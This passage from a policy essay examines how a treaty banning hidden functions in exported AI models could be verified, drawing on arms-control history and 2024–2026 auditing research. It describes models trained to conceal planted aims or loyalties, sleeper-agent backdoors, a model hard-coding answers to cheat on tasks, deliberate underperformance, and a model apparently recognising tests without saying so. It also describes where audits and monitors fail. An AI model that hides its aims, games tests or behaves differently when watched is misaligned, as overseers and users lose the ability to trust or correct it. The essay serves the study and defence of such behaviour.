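The inspectors did well with the stocks they knew about but could do little about the others. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if inspectors saw only declared models. They would also find it harder to tell when their work was finished because, unlike a destroyed shell, a model that has passed inspection can be made dangerous again if a company retrains it.

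### Intermediate-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors visited bases and watched the gates of one missile factory in each country until 2001.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, later described how Russia had disguised the tests. Russia first tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for certain other missiles, and then over less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test looked lawful, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied the accusation and accused the United States of deploying launchers in Romania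 that could fire banned missiles.

The Trump administration withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, partly because of a Russian missile that it said violated the treaty. Another reason was that China had never signed and had built many missiles of the banned kind, so the treaty had become less valuable to the United States even if Russia complied. An AI agreement between the United States and China could run into the same problem if a third country became a serious competitor.

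Russia also continued to deploy the missile during the five years between the accusation and the end of the treaty. Under the formula, detection would come in 2014 and punishment would follow at once. In practice governments argue about the evidence, consult allies and hope that the other side will back down, so the cheat can go on benefiting for years. With a backdoor, however, the victim can stop using the model as soon as it finds out.

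### The promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its own companies an advantage. The agreement wasn't a treaty and had no inspectors. It didn't cover ordinary espionage, so it forbade breaking into a defence contractor's computers for commercial gain but not for military purposes. It is the best precedent for a rule about hidden aims because such a rule would also depend on the purpose of what someone did on a computer.

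The American security company FireEye reported in 2016 that the number of networks it saw China-based groups break into each month had fallen from about 60 in early 2013 to fewer than 10. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. By then the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking. Xi was already cracking down on corruption, including among officers who may have been selling stolen data on the side, and was about to reorganise the army. The United States also threatened sanctions just before the summit. The agreement can't have started the decline, though it may have kept the numbers down.

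The agreement didn't hold. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was violating it, and the next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign they linked to the Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing had less American goodwill left to lose. This roughly fits the formula, which predicts that compliance weakens as R gets closer to P.

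### Do treaties change what states do?

In each of these cases, a government broke a promise or may have broken one. Most treaties have fewer compliance problems, and scholars disagree about what that means.

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) think that states tend to keep their agreements. They admit that this is an assumption, since nobody could count the occasions on which a state might have broken a treaty and didn't, such as the times Iraq respected Turkey's border while it was invading Kuwait. They give three reasons for the assumption. Officials have too little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every rule, so they follow existing ones. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and most feel some obligation to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes attribute most apparent violations to vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that large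 changes take. They conclude that it's usually better to help a state comply than to punish it.

In one case, habit and law seem to have restrained a government that had little enthusiasm for the rule. When the Reagan administration adopted a looser reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Congress insisted that tests of space-based defences still follow the strict one. The Pentagon set up a legal unit that checked every test against detailed internal rules. But the rules were classified and no Soviet lawyer ever saw them, so they couldn't reassure Moscow much, even if the American lawyers were perfectly honest.

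Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties but think this proves very little. They compare states to a school orchestra that has stopped rehearsing but may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier pieces. States may keep their treaties because they sign ones that require little they wouldn't have done anyway. Downs and colleagues call a treaty "deep" if it requires a large departure from what states would otherwise do, and they argue that deeper treaties need heavier punishment for violations.

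In one example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. If a treaty cuts the tariffs by 5%, the threat of two rounds of punishment is enough to sustain it. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefits of the treaty.

The arms control record gives them some support. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50% to 70%, which was close to what both sides were planning. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s restricted its members much more and was violated far more often. The United States built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations and was reluctant to act on those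 it found. The chemical weapons treaty is also a little less impressive because Congress had ordered the army in 1985, years before the United States signed, to destroy most of its old chemical weapons.

The INF Treaty is harder to classify. Downs and colleagues accept that it required real cuts, but they doubt that we can measure its depth by what the Soviet Union would have done without it, because the political system that built the missiles was about to disappear.

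Both sides of the argument cite the case of oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, an international rule limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and ships discharged at least three times the legal limit. A new agreement in 1978 required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Compliance became almost perfect, because inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks and ports could detain a ship without them, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. An AI treaty could similarly require companies to keep records of a model's training and bar models without such records from the market. That would be easier to enforce than a promise about what the model is disposed to do.

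I think Downs and colleagues are right that we can't predict from a high rate of compliance how a demanding treaty would fare. But a ban on hidden functions in exported models may not demand much of most governments. If they would lose more than they gained by planting a hidden function, they would keep the promise without much enforcement, and their compliance wouldn't be evidence that the treaty had worked. Such a treaty could still be worth having, because it would give officials a reason to reject a bad idea and make it harder for a later government to adopt one. It would probably not stop the few governments that had found a very valuable target, unless the punishment was severe.

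The reasons Chayes and Chayes give for compliance are also weaker for secret operations. A proposal to breach a public treaty normally passes through many offices, and a lawyer in any of them may object. An intelligence agency can involve very few offices.

### Who would cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg have no doubt that China would build aims against its rivals into AI models despite a treaty. They argue that China ignores the inconvenient parts of trade agreements, that Germany broke the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union broke its arms control treaties, and that a government not bound by law at home won't be bound by a treaty abroad. They also argue that China gains whenever everyone else slows down, because it is behind in AI. They cite no document or statement of Chinese intentions, so their claim is an inference from China's political system and past conduct.

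The inference has some basis. During the 2015 visit when he made the promise about hacking, Xi also said that China didn't intend to militarise the islands it was building in the South China Sea. Satellite photographs showed weapons on the islands by the end of 2016. Beijing called the weapons defensive.

But the Soviet record shows that the same government can treat two promises differently. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required such radars to be on the edge of the country. American satellites could see it, and Washington made its removal a condition for further arms treaties. In 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to tear the radar down. Meanwhile, the same leaders were running the germ weapons programme. The main differences were that the Americans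 could see the radar and that keeping it would have lost Moscow something it wanted. We would expect this from the formula, but a theory based only on the character of the regime doesn't explain it.

China might cheat to catch up, as in Gan's model, but its weaker position could also make it more likely to comply. If an unrestricted race would go badly for China, it has more to lose from a treaty's collapse than the United States does.

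Dodge and Hochberg are too generous when they say that America's institutions "precluded any form of cheating" during the Cold War. Under the SALT I agreement of 1972, both sides promised not to hide their missiles from each other's satellites. Chayes and Chayes describe how the United States then put opaque shelters over missile silos while working on them. They regard this as the kind of probing that both sides expected, and SALT II later settled the matter. The shelters were much less serious than the Soviet germ weapons programme, but American institutions did allow them.

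China's stated position is almost the opposite of the conduct Dodge and Hochberg predict. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it called on states to respect other countries' sovereignty and laws when supplying them with AI products. It also opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg regard as a way for Beijing to write the rules. Neither the statements nor the proposal bind China, and a government that planned to cheat would say the same things.

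According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let safety commitments override national security once AI becomes strategically important. The essay warns that Beijing may come to see American safety rules as a disguised attempt to contain China. It predicts that talks between the two governments will do more to help them manage crises than to limit their weapons.

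The United States is more often criticized for leaving agreements than for cheating on them. It withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 (while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying), and the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights in 2020. Announcing a withdrawal is more honest than cheating in secret, but it also affects the other side's calculations. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a one-in-three chance in each round that Washington will withdraw whatever China does, which seems plausible if a round is a four-year presidential term. Then a δ of 0.9 works like 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, and the detection rate needed to deter China from cheating rises from 0.11 to 0.67.

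Each side's suspicion of the other also gives it a reason to cheat first. Suppose a state gets nothing if it complies while its rival cheats, and has no future cooperation to lose if the rival is already cheating. If it is 90% sure that the rival is cheating, the detection rate needed to deter it from cheating rises from 11% to 61%. If it is 95% sure, no detection rate is enough, and it will cheat even if the rival has complied all along.

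## Testing a model for hidden aims

A government that is nearly certain its rival is cheating has a reason to cheat too, so a test that could show a model has no hidden aims would be almost as useful as one that could detect them. If the rival hands over a model with its weights and training data, inspectors can question the model, examine the numbers it computes as it runs, and read the text it was trained on. How inspectors would get these without learning the rival's secrets, and how they would find undeclared models, are separate problems.

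### Questions and scenarios

Asking a model about its aims sometimes works, because training that changes a model's behaviour can also change how it describes itself. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested models with planted biases about clinical matters. An automated auditor succeeded more often with the models that described their bias more readily. *Pando* (2026) used 720 models that followed simple planted decision rules. When the models explained their decisions truthfully, questioning them worked at least as well as every white-box method. But a state that plants an aim can also train the model to deny it.

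In a scenario test, inspectors set up a situation in which the hidden aim ought to show and watch what the model does, so they don't have to rely on the model's account of itself. Choosing the situation is difficult. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote sound code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told that it was 2024. Inspectors would soon notice this if they varied the year, but not if they varied only the customer's nationality.

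Inspectors can get clues about which situations to test from the model itself. A language model will continue any text, so they can have it write the user's side of a conversation. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained a model to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and normal feedback to everyone else. Ordinary questioning rarely uncovered this. When an automated auditor had the model write users' messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, so the auditor tried other employers and saw the difference in feedback. On two versions of the model, the auditor succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts. This is encouraging because the behaviour of a model that treats a rival's users worse also depends on who the user is, so it might invent users from the rival's defence ministry.

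A model may also behave differently in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a Claude model's internal activity into sentences. In one simulation, Claude could have blackmailed an engineer but didn't. The tool's output included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", though Claude had written nothing of the kind. In a test of destructive actions during coding, the tool found signs 16% of the time that Claude had recognised the test, which Claude's own text again didn't mention. The figure was below 1% for ordinary conversations. The tool makes mistakes, so these rates are rough, but inspectors can't assume that a model that behaves well in a test will also behave well in use.

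### Probes and sparse autoencoders

White-box tests examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The activations change with every word, while the model's weights stay the same.

A probe is a simple formula that turns the activations into a score:

score = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

The a's are activations and the v's are numbers that belong to the probe. To build a probe, an inspector might record activations from 1,000 cases in which a model inserted flaws into code and 1,000 in which it wrote sound code. A computer then chooses the v's so that flawed cases score high and sound cases score low. A high score on new work is then a warning. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that simple probes could detect when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. It is unclear whether such probes would work on a model trained to deceive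 inspectors.

Probes have two weaknesses here. To build one, the inspector first needs examples of the bad behaviour or something similar. A probe can also succeed without revealing anything wrong. One that detects from the activations that a customer is American doesn't show that the model treats Americans worse, since any good model keeps track of who its customer is.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need examples of the suspected behaviour. It learns to rewrite each list of activations as a mixture of a few patterns from a large collection:

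activations ≈ f₁ × pattern 1 + f₂ × pattern 2 + …

Each f is the strength of one pattern. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the activations accurately and penalises it for using many patterns at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any given word. Researchers then look at the passages that activate a pattern most strongly and make an educated guess at a label for the pattern, such as "criticism of government".

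Sheshadri and colleagues tested a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when somebody mentioned specific legislation. An auditor that could only chat with the model discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor succeeded in 8, because it saw patterns about regulation and criticism of government and so knew what to ask about. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The autoencoder showed patterns about the format of programming problems, but the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

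Anthropic describes a natural language autoencoder that skips the labelling. One copy of the model turns activations into a sentence, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activations from that sentence alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the sentence has to carry information about the activations. It can still contain invented details, and the method takes too much computation to run on every word of a long conversation.

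### Reading the training data

Inspectors can learn from training data how a behaviour got into a model, which they can't learn from questioning the model or examining its activations. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, checks of the training data caught a planted loyalty that black-box audits had missed. But training sets are enormous. Anthropic planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents. If those were hidden among a billion, a random sample of a million would have only about a 22% chance of including any of them. An AI system could read all billion, but if it wrongly flagged one innocent document in a thousand, people would have about a million false alarms to check.

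Searching the training data is much easier with a lead. If scenario tests suggest that a model writes worse code for one ministry, inspectors can search the data for that ministry's name. They can also concentrate on the later stages of training, which use far less text. But inspectors can only search the data they receive, and a state could withhold the incriminating part.

### The 2025 auditing exercise

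In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind trial in which people investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model to exploit errors in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. If a grader mistakenly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, for example, the model would add chocolate. They had also trained the model to conceal this objective.

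Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This exercise suggests that inspectors need more than black-box access, though people often cite it as proof. Only one team was limited to black-box access, and a different team might have succeeded. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the exercise doesn't show how much each helped.

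Later work suggests that the training data mattered a lot. According to Anthropic, the interpretability tools that had worked in such exercises did so by leading the auditor to the incriminating training data. When Anthropic repeated the exercise without giving the auditor that data, the auditor found the right answer in 12% to 15% of attempts with the natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% with other tools. An inspector who receives a state's model weights but not its training records would probably get results closer to these than to those of the three successful teams.

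### The best results of 2026

In a much larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in an open-weight Llama model using four combinations of training methods, which gave 56 models. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to their behaviours. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

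| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 35.5% |
| **Activations adjusted towards honesty** | 22.3% |
| **Reports from automated scenario tests** | 30.9% |
| **Many answers whose opening words a helper model supplied** | 51.6% |
| **Many users' messages written by the suspect model** | 53.2% |
| **Many continuations of raw text by the suspect model** | 58.0% |

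The three best tools are all black-box. Adjusting the models' activations worsened the results, because the models then admitted to misconduct they had never learned and the auditor followed false leads. When given scenario reports, the auditor questioned the models about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and much of that questioning followed the reports' suggestions.

The auditor's success rate varied widely with how the models had been trained. Across all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had stronger training against disclosure. With the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A state with competent engineers would presumably produce models more like those in the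 hardest group.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the highest score on this benchmark in *Introspection Adapters*. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model and trained a small add-on that made each copy describe its own behaviour. The add-on often produced correct descriptions for copies it had not been trained on, too. The auditor succeeded in 59% of runs with the add-on, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. This lead may be smaller than it looks, because Sheshadri and colleagues later found a fault in some of their own training data and got the 58.0% above by repeating their experiments on corrected models.

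The add-on also made progress on detecting models that deliberately underperform on tests. Shenoy and colleagues report that none of ten earlier detection methods reliably identified such models in an exercise run by Britain's AI Security Institute. With the add-on, 33.0% of these models' answers mentioned underperforming on purpose, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't do it. A model with a hidden aim to write weak code for a rival's ministries would also be underperforming on purpose, but only for selected customers.

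A state's own model would be harder to test. To use the add-on, researchers need an original model from which they can make copies with known behaviours. When Shenoy and colleagues tried it on two behaviours that were already in the original, the share of answers that revealed them fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. If a government had built in its aim from the start, no clean version would exist, and inspectors would have to work with an original that already contained the aim.

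The benchmarks may also overstate how well the tools work. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by giving a finished model brief extra training on it, which can leave unusually clear traces. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, compared this with more realistic training. They planted three harmless quirks in small models, such as mentioning submarines when discussing military matters, and made sure that each quirk appeared about equally often whatever the training method. White-box tools were often less successful when the quirk had entered through the model's regular training, and generally much less successful when the model had picked it up by distillation. Nobody has shown that this holds for the largest models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with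 ones that arise naturally, which matters because inspectors need to recognise both.

Testing also has a mathematical limit. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, no feasible test can find certain backdoors in machine learning models, so inspectors can never guarantee that a model has none. But the proof doesn't cover every hidden aim. An aim that has to work on a rival's ordinary users must respond to things those users ordinarily write, which inspectors can also write when they test the model.

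### What a flag would mean

Even a fairly accurate test can produce more false accusations than true ones. Suppose 5% of the models that inspectors examine violate a treaty. The test catches 60% of the violators and wrongly flags 5% of the others. With 2,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Violates the treaty** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Complies** | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
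| **Total** | 155 | 1,845 | 2,000 |

A flagged model has about a 39% chance (60 in 155) of being a violator. For a model that passes, the chance falls from 5% to about 2.2% (40 in 1,845).

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The 60% is close to the best benchmark score, but the auditor in that benchmark had ten guesses and could assume there was something to find. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't show how often the auditor would report one in a model that had none.

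How a government interprets a flag also depends on how common it thought violations were before the test. A government that thought only 1% of such models violated the treaty would put the probability of a violation after a flag at 11%, while one that thought 30% did would put it at 84%. Washington and Beijing could therefore accept the same test result, both reason correctly from their prior beliefs, and still disagree about whether a Chinese model violated the treaty.

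A second test would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. In the invented example, a model that failed both would have about an 88% chance of being a violator. But the same innocent quirk could easily make a model fail both tests. If a model writes slightly worse code for foreign customers because of its training data, every test that measures the code will detect the difference.

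If a country submitted 20 honest models a year, the test would have a 64% chance of flagging at least one, so inspectors should respond to a flag by asking for training records.

### Are planted loyalties easier to catch than accidents?

Dave Banerjee, who wrote the *AI Integrity* threat assessment with Onni Aarne, is more hopeful than these results might suggest. He gives five reasons why a secret loyalty should be easier to defend against than misalignment, where harmful aims emerge from training without anyone wanting them. He mostly discusses attacks on a company that wants to keep its models free of secret loyalties. His reasons don't all hold when the suspect is a state, particularly one that controls the developer.

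Banerjee's first reason is that the method used to plant a loyalty may also provide a way to detect it. Defenders can use the same method on their own model and study the traces it leaves. The attacker also needs a way to check that the loyalty works, and defenders might discover it. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, and it is weaker against a state, because a government can keep its method secret and the traces vary with the training method, as Szablewski and colleagues found. Defenders also need as much computing power as the attacker, which only a few countries have.

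He also expects attackers to give the work to automated AI researchers. Someone would have to instruct those systems in plain language, so a company could catch the plot by monitoring what its staff type. This would work well against a foreign spy inside an American company. But a government that runs the plot through its own company controls the logs, and it can use human engineers instead.

Buyers can also have competing companies' models check each other's work, because if one company's model favours a certain person, its competitors' models probably don't. A state can weaken this protection by giving several of its companies the same order. Four Chinese models behaved very differently in Booz Allen's trials, which gave no sign of such an order. Even if a state did this, buyers could still check a Chinese model against an American one, as long as they trust at least one of them.

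Catching an attacker once may be enough, because a company can dismiss an engineer and prosecutors can charge him, whereas accidental misalignment can come back in the next training run. Banerjee concedes that this is less true of states. Nobody can dismiss an intelligence agency, and a government whose operation fails at one company can try another. Exposure would still make another attempt harder, since buyers would examine that country's next model more closely.

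His last reason is that there are few plausible principals. He counts about 25 that deserve priority, including senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and the United States, and at most 2,000 if every insider with access to training is included. Testers can therefore look for loyalty to particular names. This reason is strongest when the suspect is a state, because inspectors of a Chinese model already know which government to test for. Testing 25 principals in 400 situations, with 20 conversations each, would take 200,000 conversations, while testing one principal would take 8,000. But inspectors still have to think of the right situations, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that knowing the principal raised detection only modestly.

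A company guarding its own models against a foreign government is much better placed to find hidden aims than foreign inspectors examining a model that a government built for itself. The company has the logs, the data and earlier versions of the weights.

### From a finding to a government

Even if inspectors found a hidden aim and everyone agreed that it was real and deliberate, they still wouldn't know who had put it there. One model in *AuditBench*, for example, is loyal to Russia's interests, but researchers in a programme run by an American company planted that loyalty without Russia's involvement.

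Planting a behaviour in a model doesn't require a state's resources. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users get around the model's safeguards. An inspector who found that weakness and knew only that R1 was Chinese could easily have blamed DeepSeek or the Chinese government.

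Because a loyalty also shows who would benefit from it, a third party could plant one to frame someone. A country that wanted to break up an agreement between the United States and China could poison a Chinese model so that it appeared to favour Beijing, then help American testers find the evidence. A government would have to consider this possibility before retaliating, even though it may sound far-fetched.

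To connect the aim to a government, inspectors would need to know who added the relevant data, when, and on whose instructions. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep auditable records of what data they used and where it came from. Such records could lead inspectors to an outsider's repository or to an engineer's account. Showing that an official gave the order would take further evidence, such as messages or a witness, which a guilty government would have good reason to suppress.

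### The testers' own interests

Governments also need to test the models their own officials use, and their testers may not be neutral. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, in a commentary for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, point out that the American agencies able to run such tests all belong to the executive branch. Those agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to China or to a developer, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the officials they answer to.

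The executive branch also has much power over the developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's main AI testing centre, grants export licences for chips, and other agencies can bring antitrust cases. A company might bias its model to please these agencies without being asked. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, another version of the commentary, adds that a government can use the access it has for verifying a model to shape it too.

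Dillingham and colleagues give no example of a company biasing a model in this way. Their main precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts, and the Supreme Court never decided whether that pressure was lawful. The Pentagon's warning about hidden biases in Claude, made during its contract dispute with Anthropic, is a closer example of the conflict of interest. An agency with this much leverage might overlook a model's loyalty to the agency, but it might also exaggerate the faults of a company it wanted to punish.

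FAI wants Congress to create a testing body outside the executive branch, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Companies might welcome it, because they could tell an official who asked for a hidden loyalty that the testers would find it. Given the results so far, that would be an exaggeration unless the testers had the training data as well as the weights. FAI suggests that independent researchers start testing commercial models in the meantime, but they would usually have only black-box access.

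An independent American tester would do more to protect Americans from their own government than to reassure Beijing, which would still have to trust an American institution. The same problem is more obvious with Chinese testing, because a certificate from the authorities that enforce China's content rules would give Washington very little evidence about whether a model favoured the Chinese state.

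## Inspecting training and deployment without exposing secrets

Inspectors who can't rely on a suspect government's own certificate would want to examine the model's weights and training data themselves. But a leading model's weights are among its developer's most valuable secrets, and among the easiest to use once stolen. Someone who copies them can run the model the same day, whereas a spy who copies a warhead design still needs plutonium and a factory.

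*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describes the general dilemma. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it makes the state less safe, and sometimes no arrangement does both. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the great powers' arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in the disputes over Iraq's weapons after 1991. Iraq had some reason to worry about inspections. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

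Suppose a treaty gives a state 10 units of benefit, and deterring cheating takes at least a 30% chance of detection. If inspectors can only query the state's model, they learn no secrets but catch 10% of violations, which is too few to deter cheating. If the state hands over everything, they catch 60%, but losing its secrets does the state 25 units of harm, which outweighs the treaty's benefit. A treaty would become possible if inspectors had a method that let them catch 35% of violations and did the state only 4 units of harm. Most research on AI inspection is a search for such a method.

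The inspectors have secrets too, because a developer that knows the tests in advance can train its model to pass them.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector may want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but its owner can't let anyone see the design. One solution is a sealed instrument that measures the object's radiation and shows only a green or a red light. The inspector then has to worry that the instrument always shows green, and the owner has to worry that it records more than it shows.

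In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that never records the secret. The inspector fires neutrons through the object, and detectors on the far side count how many get through, which depends on the design. Before the test, the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count:

starting count = N − count expected from a genuine warhead

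final reading = starting count + neutrons that get through

If N is 1,000 and a genuine warhead would let 600 neutrons reach a detector, the owner starts that detector at 400. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. A fake might bring some detectors to 850 and others to 1,100. The owner could choose starting counts that suit a fake, so the inspector also tests a reference warhead and decides at random which set of detectors to use on which object.

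This shows only that two objects match. The inspector still needs a reason to believe that the reference is genuine, such as having picked it from a deployed missile. Matching is also the easy part of an AI inspection, because a short digital fingerprint can show that two copies of a model are identical. Inspectors have no comparable way to check whether a model has a hidden aim, since nobody has a reference model known to have none.

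### Six ways to check a state's declarations

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the inspectors' work into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the state's declarations are true, that the declared models and data are allowed, that the known sites did no other large jobs, and that there are no large hidden sites. A sensible violator will cheat where detection is least likely. If the chances of detection for the four tasks were 90%, 60%, 80% and 10%, the inspectors would have about a 10% chance of catching the violator.

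The paper describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks:

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in AI chips** | The chips sign records of what they have run | The chips' maker may be helping the violator |
| **Network taps** | Devices copy data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | The most thorough taps require new hardware around the chips |
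| **Sensors** | Power meters and similar instruments show roughly how hard the chips worked | The estimates are imprecise |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff can report violations privately | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| **National intelligence** | Each side's agencies look for violations | Other countries can't easily check what they find |

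Governments could start using the last three fairly soon. The first three need much more research, and Baker and colleagues think a determined state could get around them until that research is done. The first could also be extremely expensive. If existing chips turned out to be too insecure, replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Companies have since bought many more chips.

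Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also conclude that most of the technical methods are years from being ready. They are more hopeful about physical inspections, because inspectors with access to a data centre can count the chips and put up cameras with existing technology.

To see how the methods would fit together, suppose two rival countries have agreed not to put hidden functions in the models they export. A company in one country wants to sell a coding model to the other, and the seller's government invites the buyer's inspectors.

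### Declaring the sites and the model

The government declares its large data centres, the chips in them and what the chips have been used for. It also declares the model by making its weights, training data and code available for inspection in some protected form. The locations of the data centres are less sensitive than the weights. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

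Inspectors can check the list of chips by counting them. In future they might also check from a distance, by having a chip answer a coded message from a server whose position they know. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × response time / 2

and a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres. This works only if the secret key that signs the answer stays inside the chip. A state that extracted the key could send the chip elsewhere and have another computer answer for it.

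None of this helps with sites that the government leaves off its list. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites reliably reveal data centres down to about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A site that size needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

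The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study. A program that classified satellite images found every data centre in the study's sample above that size and missed the smaller ones. A state that disguised a site might hide more. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though intelligence agencies may know more than outside researchers.

Sales records narrow the search for hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to follow because only a few companies can make the essential parts. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, at the start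 of the treaty.

### Accounting for the computing

The inspectors next work out whether the declared jobs explain what the chips did. Suppose the government has declared 100,000 H100s, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. It says they spent the month on one training run of 10²⁶ operations. To convert this into chip-hours, the inspectors calculate

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (top speed per hour × efficiency)

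An H100 can do at most about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% efficiency, the run would have taken 69.4 million chip-hours, or nearly the whole month. If the company's engineers secretly reached 45%, the run would have taken only 61.7 million, leaving the government 7.7 million chip-hours for undeclared work.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume companies use their chips very efficiently, so that a violator gains nothing by understating its efficiency. An honest company with mediocre engineers would then appear to be hiding something. They propose helping that company improve, perhaps in return for payment. Rivals would then be giving each other technical advice. Power meters also help, but no simple formula converts a chip's power use into a number of operations.

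AI chips could in principle sign a record of every job they run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the H100 already has a built-in secret key, checks that its basic software is genuine, and can prove this to a remote computer. But companies designed these features to protect customers from ordinary hackers, not to protect inspectors from a government that might have the chip designer's help. Intel reported that 55 weaknesses were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this kind of technology.

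*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that takes a fingerprint, or hash, of everything passing through a data centre's outside cables. A hash is a short number calculated from the data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they pick some, and the company has to produce the matching data inside a protected facility.

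Neither side has to trust the other's chips. A passive piece of glass splits the light in the cable, so the company can see everything the inspectors receive. The gateway also evens out the timing of messages and replaces technical details that could hide a code, such as connection numbers, with random numbers. Both sides generate these numbers together, so neither can choose them.

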